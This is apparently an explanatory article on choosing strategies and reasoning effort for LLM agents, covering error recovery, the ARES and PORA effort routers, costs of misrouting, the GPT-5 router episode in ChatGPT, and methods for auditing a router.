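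In longer tasks, an agent's actions provide further signals, but a single error is usually a poor reason to switch. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 agent runs. The agents resolved 725 of those errors (52%) without help, often within a few steps. One agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake one step later, and returned to the airline's site. In 172 of the recoveries, the agent showed no clear sign that it had noticed the error.

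Three models using desktop applications and browsers recovered from 55% of their errors, while a GPT-5 agent on a separate set of web tasks recovered from 33%. Because recovery rates varied this much, Duan and colleagues built a predictor that reads the goal and up to five recent steps and estimates whether the agent will recover. It scored 9% higher, in relative terms, than the best existing method on a measure that weights recoveries and failures to recover equally. Better prediction could avoid needless interruptions, but it doesn't guarantee that a new strategy will work.

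Leaving the agent alone indefinitely doesn't work either. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examines 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 38 of them the agent settled too early on a poor strategy, and in 13 it kept repeating invalid actions despite explicit negative feedback. Noticing a problem may not be enough for an agent to recover from it. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) takes command-line tasks with a known solution and makes a hidden change that breaks that solution. Across seven models, whether an agent observed the change did not by itself explain whether it recovered.

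The surrounding program can watch for stalls instead of relying on the model to notice them. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) describes a monitor that checks each proposed tool call before it runs and inspects the result before the agent resumes reasoning. A simple thing to track is the "loop escape" rate from *SciAgentGym* (2026):

$$1 - P(\text{same action and another failure} \mid \text{failure}).$$

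This measure doesn't penalise an agent for repeating a call if the repeat works, as it may after a time-out.

Debates can also stall, so Liu and colleagues end a debate when the two models keep their conflicting answers, or swap them, for two rounds in a row. On MMLU, this cut average token use from 2,753 to 1,977 with no loss of accuracy. For a tool-using agent, a reasonable starting rule is to allow a few steps for recovery and switch strategies after repeated identical failures. The right number of steps will depend on the model and the task.

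### Choosing effort at every step

An agent can also keep its strategy and change how long it thinks before each action. In *Ares*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter router to choose low, medium or high effort based on the history so far. To create the training labels, they generally took a short successful run and tried each step three times at every effort level. Each step's label was the lowest level that produced the right action all three times. On τ-bench, they then trained the router further with reinforcement learning, rewarding success and penalising effort.

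The agent itself ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. The τ-bench figures include the extra training.

| Benchmark | Always low | Always medium | Always high | ARES | Reasoning tokens saved against high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail | 35.0% | 47.3% | 54.8% | 58.5% | 53% |
| τ-bench airline | 32.0% | 42.0% | 38.0% | 42.0% | 85% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | 8.0% | 34.0% | 42.7% | 41.3% | 42% |
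| WebArena (tasks on simulated websites) | 37.4% | 42.6% | 45.0% | 46.5% | 45% |

ARES saved a large share of the reasoning tokens without a clear loss of accuracy. It beat constant high effort by only about four tasks on τ-bench retail and two on WebArena. On the airline tasks, constant medium effort matched ARES's accuracy with about a quarter fewer reasoning tokens, so a developer should try each fixed level before training a router. When GPT-5 was asked to choose the effort level on the retail tasks, the agent scored only 40.0%.

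On WebArena, the router mostly selected low effort for the first few steps. It selected high effort most often when the agent returned to an earlier page or changed its plan. This suggests that extra thinking helps most when the agent has to reconsider its approach.

ARES learns which effort level gets the next action right, but a small mistake now may matter only much later. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PORA*, train on the final outcome instead. They save the state of a task partway through and finish it twice, once with a short reasoning allowance for the next step and once with a long one. A small controller learns to predict how much the long allowance improves the result ($\hat{Q}$) and how much later work it saves ($\hat{G}$). Before each action, it calculates

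$$U = \hat{Q} + \lambda\hat{G} - p_O O - p_H H,$$

and chooses the long allowance if $U \geq 0$. The terms $O$ and $H$ measure the pressure on the remaining budget, $p_O$ and $p_H$ are learned prices, and $\lambda$ sets the value of saving work.

The table compares PORA with the same agent using a fixed allowance. Both use Gemma 4 31B. The memory tasks test whether an agent can store information and find it again.

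| Benchmark | Always short | Always long | PORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, key–value store | 74.2% | 73.5% | 77.4% |
| Memory, vector store | 71.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% |
| Memory, running summary | 79.4% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% |
| τ-bench retail | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| MATH500 | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.4% |

PORA beat both fixed allowances in five of the six settings, though in three of those five it solved only one or two more tasks than the better allowance. On LiveCodeBench it also used about half as many tokens as always reasoning at length. When the researchers shuffled the training outcomes among the saved states, PORA solved 83 of 126 programming problems instead of 93, so the controller had probably learned something useful about when to think longer.

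Most of the paper's headline result, a lead of 17 to 33 points over other methods on the memory tasks, does not come from choosing the allowance. With the key–value store, the best of the other methods scored 44.5%, while PORA's agent scored 74.2% even with the short allowance at every step. Choosing the allowance added only 3.2 points.

PORA's training method also requires restoring a task to exactly the same state and running it twice, which not every environment allows. ARES lists reuse of the prompt cache across effort levels as an advantage. But on services such as Anthropic's, changing the effort level can invalidate the cache, so a developer should compare the total cost as well as the number of reasoning tokens.

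## What happens when the wrong strategy is chosen?

The wrong strategy can make an agent answer incorrectly, waste compute, or both. The harm depends heavily on the task. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with GPT-5, the worst of six strategies trailed the best by 44 percentage points on GAIA, where agents need web search, but by only 6 on MMLU, where the model can usually answer without looking anything up.

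### Four kinds of harm

Misrouting can do harm in four ways:

- The agent lacks a fact and has no tool to look it up.
- Steps that the task didn't need introduce new errors.
- The model reviews a wrong answer and approves it.
- The agent gets the same result with more tokens or a longer wait.

Zhou and colleagues describe in detail four GPT-5 tasks that illustrate all of these. The table gives the result and token count for one run of each strategy.

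| Strategy | Statistics | Polish television | Rice production | Knot theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | right, 900 | wrong, 5,192 | wrong, 648 | wrong, 5,300 |
| CoT | right, 1,872 | wrong, 4,566 | wrong, 966 | wrong, 7,849 |
| ReAct | wrong, 1,350 | right, 21,248 | right, 11,174 | wrong, 86,430 |
| Plan-then-execute | wrong, 1,878 | right, 15,417 | right, 25,600 | wrong, 103,027 |
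| Self-critique | wrong, 3,064 | right, 13,177 | wrong, 32,650 | wrong, 79,097 |
| ReCode | right, 1,536 | wrong, 1,889 | wrong, 9,168 | wrong, 13,132 |

Without a search tool, the model had to guess the character's name in the television question and the country in the rice question. Choosing direct answering for questions that need a search is an easy mistake to overlook because the model produces the wrong answer quickly and with few tokens. On the rice question, direct answering used 648 tokens, about 6% of what ReAct used to answer correctly.

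**Needless steps.** In the statistics question about the dialysis centre and the towel factory, the centre should worry more about missing a fault, and the factory about halting production for no reason, according to the answer key. In all three wrong runs, the model answered that missing a fault was worse in both places. Zhou and colleagues blame extended reasoning, but the token counts don't fit that explanation well. CoT answered correctly with more tokens than ReAct and almost exactly as many as plan-then-execute. The calculator experiments by Zhang and colleagues are better evidence that unneeded tools cause errors.

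On the statistics question, the model reviewed its wrong answer and replied "SATISFACTORY". On the rice question, it kept its wrong answer, India, after ten tool calls. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the review reinforced the model's original answer. That may be right, but ReCode also answered India after searching, and it had no review, so the model may have given the search results too little weight. Saving the answer before each review would show whether self-critique replaced a right answer or failed to correct a wrong one.

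Every strategy failed on the knot-theory question, so a better choice could only have saved tokens. The question asks for the product of eight numbers, each the dimension of a space associated with a set of linked loops. Each time, the model guessed that the $n$th number was $n + 1$, which gives 2 × 3 × … × 9 = 362,880. The correct answer is 2,490,840,000. The six runs used about 295,000 tokens in total, and plan-then-execute used 19 times as many as direct answering.

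### Chosen cases don't show how often

Zhou and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate patterns, and each result comes from a single run, so the cases show how failures can happen but not how often they do.

A strategy that fails on one question can still score higher on the whole benchmark. ReAct failed on the statistics question, which comes from MMLU, while direct answering succeeded. Over all 100 MMLU questions, however, GPT-5 scored 89% with ReAct and 88% with direct answering, so ReAct must have gained at least as many questions as it lost. The rice question comes from SEAL, the set of questions about recent events. Self-critique got that question wrong and ReAct got it right, but over all 50 SEAL questions, self-critique scored 46% and ReAct 28%. A developer who chose a strategy for recent events based on the rice question would have picked the one that did worse on the benchmark.

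### Measuring the loss

The loss from misrouting is the success probability of the best available strategy minus that of the chosen one. If $p(i,s)$ is the probability that strategy $s$ solves task $i$, the loss is

$$L(i,s) = \max_r p(i,r) - p(i,s).$$

The loss from a wrong choice is the best strategy's success rate minus the success rate of the strategy the router picked. It is zero if the router picks the best strategy and can never be negative. For example, if direct answering would solve a statistics question in nine runs out of ten and ReAct in eight, choosing ReAct lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points.

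This definition leaves out cost. To include it, a developer can put a value $v$ on a correct answer and choose the strategy with the highest

$$v\,p(i,s) - c(i,s),$$

where $c(i,s)$ is the cost of the run in the same units. On the knot-theory question, every strategy's chance of success with GPT-5 was probably close to zero, so the cheapest one was the best choice. On the television question, ReAct used about 16,000 more tokens than direct answering. If that is typical of GAIA, where ReAct raised GPT-5's success rate by 44 points, each additional correct answer costs about 36,000 tokens. ReAct is then worth choosing if a correct answer is worth more than that.

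### How accurate must a router be?

Suppose half of an agent's tasks resemble HumanEval and half resemble GAIA, and the agent can use ReAct or ReCode, which reasons by writing and running code. GPT-5's scores give these results:

| Policy | Code tasks | Search tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ReAct | 86% | 72% | 79% |
| Always ReCode | 95% | 38% | 66.5% |
| Code to ReCode, search to ReAct | 95% | 72% | 83.5% |
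| The reverse | 86% | 38% | 62% |

Perfect routing gains 4.5 points over always using ReAct, and completely wrong routing loses 17. If a router is right on a share $q$ of each kind of task, its score in per cent is

$$62 + 21.5q.$$

To beat 79%, $q$ must be above 17/21.5, which is coincidentally also about 79%. A router that is right three times out of four would score 78.1%, slightly worse than having no router.

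The overall share of correct choices can also be a misleading measure of a router, because sending a search task to ReCode loses 34 points while sending a code task to ReAct loses only 9. For example, two routers could each choose correctly on 79% of tasks but score differently. One that routes all code tasks but only 58% of search tasks correctly would score 76.4%, while one that routes all search tasks but only 58% of code tasks correctly would score 81.6%.

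This router should therefore choose ReAct when in doubt. Choosing ReCode instead gains 9 points on a code task but loses 34 on any other task. If $P$ is the probability that a task is a code task, ReCode scores higher on average only if $9P > 34(1 - P)$, which means that $P$ must be above 79%.

These thresholds are only as reliable as the scores used to calculate them. ReCode's lead on code is nine tasks out of 100, and formatting faults may explain some of it. If the true lead were four tasks, the router would need to be right 89% of the time. With the original scores but only 10% code tasks, the threshold rises to 97%, because routing can improve results on only a few tasks, while mistakes can lower them on many.

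A real router could tell these two benchmarks apart almost perfectly, since one requires writing a Python function and the other requires finding a fact on the web. The calculation matters more for tasks that look alike but need different strategies.

### ChatGPT's automatic switching

OpenAI's router in ChatGPT broke on the day GPT-5 launched. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router chose between a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model for harder ones, based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". The case is therefore evidence about routing between models and levels of reasoning, and only an analogy for choosing among strategies such as ReAct and debate.

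The day after GPT-5 launched on 7 August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been out of action "for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. The software developer Willison (2025) reproduces the post, and Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quotes the same passage. Both rely on Altman's account, which doesn't give the number of questions affected or the drop in accuracy, or explain where the questions went. The fast model probably answered many that the reasoning model should have handled.

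Altman also announced changes to the "decision boundary", the rule for sending a question to one model or the other. This suggests that the router was routing some questions poorly even when it worked. OpenAI promised to show more clearly which model was answering and to make it easier to request thinking manually.

In *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, Goldman (2025) links the complaints to the router, but users had other grievances. Within eight days of launching GPT-5, OpenAI had brought back GPT-4o for paid users and made GPT-5's personality warmer after complaints that it was too reserved. The scale of the backlash is therefore a poor measure of misrouting.

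OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record how the company then gave the choice back to users:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 12 August 2025 | Users can choose "Auto", "Fast" or "Thinking" |
| 17 September 2025 | Plus, Business and Pro users can set how long GPT-5 thinks |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant, the fast model, begins to do some reasoning of its own on harder questions |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI removes automatic switching to reasoning for Free and Go users |
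| 14 September 2026 | OpenAI removes it for Plus and Pro users, but keeps automatic switching for safety purposes |

By the end of October 2026, most users set the level of thinking themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes one remaining exception, a setting in ChatGPT Business that lets the system add thinking automatically when a user selects the fast option.

These changes don't prove that the router chose badly. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that, by Altman's figures from shortly after the launch, the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. That was expensive for OpenAI, which also told WIRED that Free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. A router can improve accuracy and still be a bad product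 if people don't want to wait. But almost no free users chose reasoning before the router existed. If they went back to that habit, the fast model now answers many hard questions that would benefit from more thought, though its own reasoning should recover some of the loss.

OpenAI also used routing for sensitive conversations. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system could switch models for a single message on an emotional topic (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). At the time, the system sent messages that showed acute distress to reasoning models. On 3 October, OpenAI began sending them to an updated GPT-5 Instant, which it said now performed just as well and replied faster. A routing rule can thus become outdated when one of the available models improves.

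Choosing the thinking time manually doesn't remove the risk of a fault. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time for two of GPT-5.2's settings and accidentally shortened a third, "Extended". Until OpenAI corrected the mistake on 4 February, people who had asked for longer thinking got less than before.

### How to audit a router

A router's logs show which strategy it chose and how the task ended, but not what another strategy would have done. User behaviour fills only part of this gap. OpenAI trained its router partly on when users switched models and which responses they preferred, but a person who receives a fluent wrong answer about rice production has no reason to switch. A developer can get better evidence by running a random sample of tasks under a second strategy:

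1. **Draw the sample at random.** About 5% of tasks is a reasonable start. Auditing only the failures would make any second strategy look good, because it could gain tasks but never lose one.
2. **Run the second strategy separately.** It should use the same model and start from the same state, in a copy of the environment where it can't send a real email or change a real file. The best fixed strategy is a good choice, because the comparison then shows whether the router is worth having at all.
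3. **Score both results in the same way.** The grader shouldn't know which strategy produced which answer. For questions with short answers, people need to check only the cases where the two answers differ, since identical answers can't favour either strategy.
4. **Compare the results by task type.** An average over all tasks can hide large errors in opposite directions.

If the second strategy alone solves $g$ of $n$ tasks and the router's choice alone solves $l$, the second strategy's advantage is $(g - l)/n$. Its standard error is roughly $\sqrt{g + l}/n$. In this invented audit, the router answered 600 tasks directly and the developer reran them with ReAct:

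| Task type | Tasks | Only direct answering succeeded | Only ReAct succeeded | ReAct's advantage (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs | 200 | 8 | 10 | +1.0 | 2.1 |
| Recent events | 200 | 6 | 30 | +12.0 | 3.0 |
| School mathematics | 200 | 22 | 4 | −9.0 | 2.5 |
| All | 600 | 36 | 44 | +1.3 | 1.5 |

The breakdown shows that the router should send questions about recent events to ReAct and keep answering school mathematics directly, even though the overall result suggests that the choice of strategy hardly matters.

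Some of the 30 recent-events tasks that only ReAct solved will be due to luck, so the developer should rely on the net difference of 24. If the data is split into 20 types with no real differences, about one type would show a gap of two standard errors by chance, so it is worth confirming a surprising result on a new sample before changing the router.

Auditing can take fairly few extra tokens. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 used about 7,000 tokens per task with the router and 14,000 with ReAct. Rerunning 5% of tasks with ReAct would add an average of about 700 tokens per task, or 10%.

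Some tasks can't be run twice, such as a live conversation with a customer. For these, the developer can send a random share to the second strategy and compare success rates between the two groups. This takes more tasks than running both strategies on each task to get the same precision. With 400 tasks in each group and a success rate of about 80%, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points. If the developer could run both strategies on the same 400 tasks, and exactly one of the two succeeded on 13% of them, the standard error would be 1.8 points.

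Developers need a faster way than an audit to detect a complete failure of the router. The simplest is to track the share of tasks that go to each strategy. If 20% normally go to ReAct, the chance that none of the next 50 do is about 1 in 70,000, so a gap that long almost certainly means something has broken or the tasks have changed. The program should then fall back on the best fixed strategy, which may not be the cheapest. To catch a fault like the one in ChatGPT's "Extended" setting, a developer can run a fixed set of test questions every day and record how many thinking tokens each setting uses.
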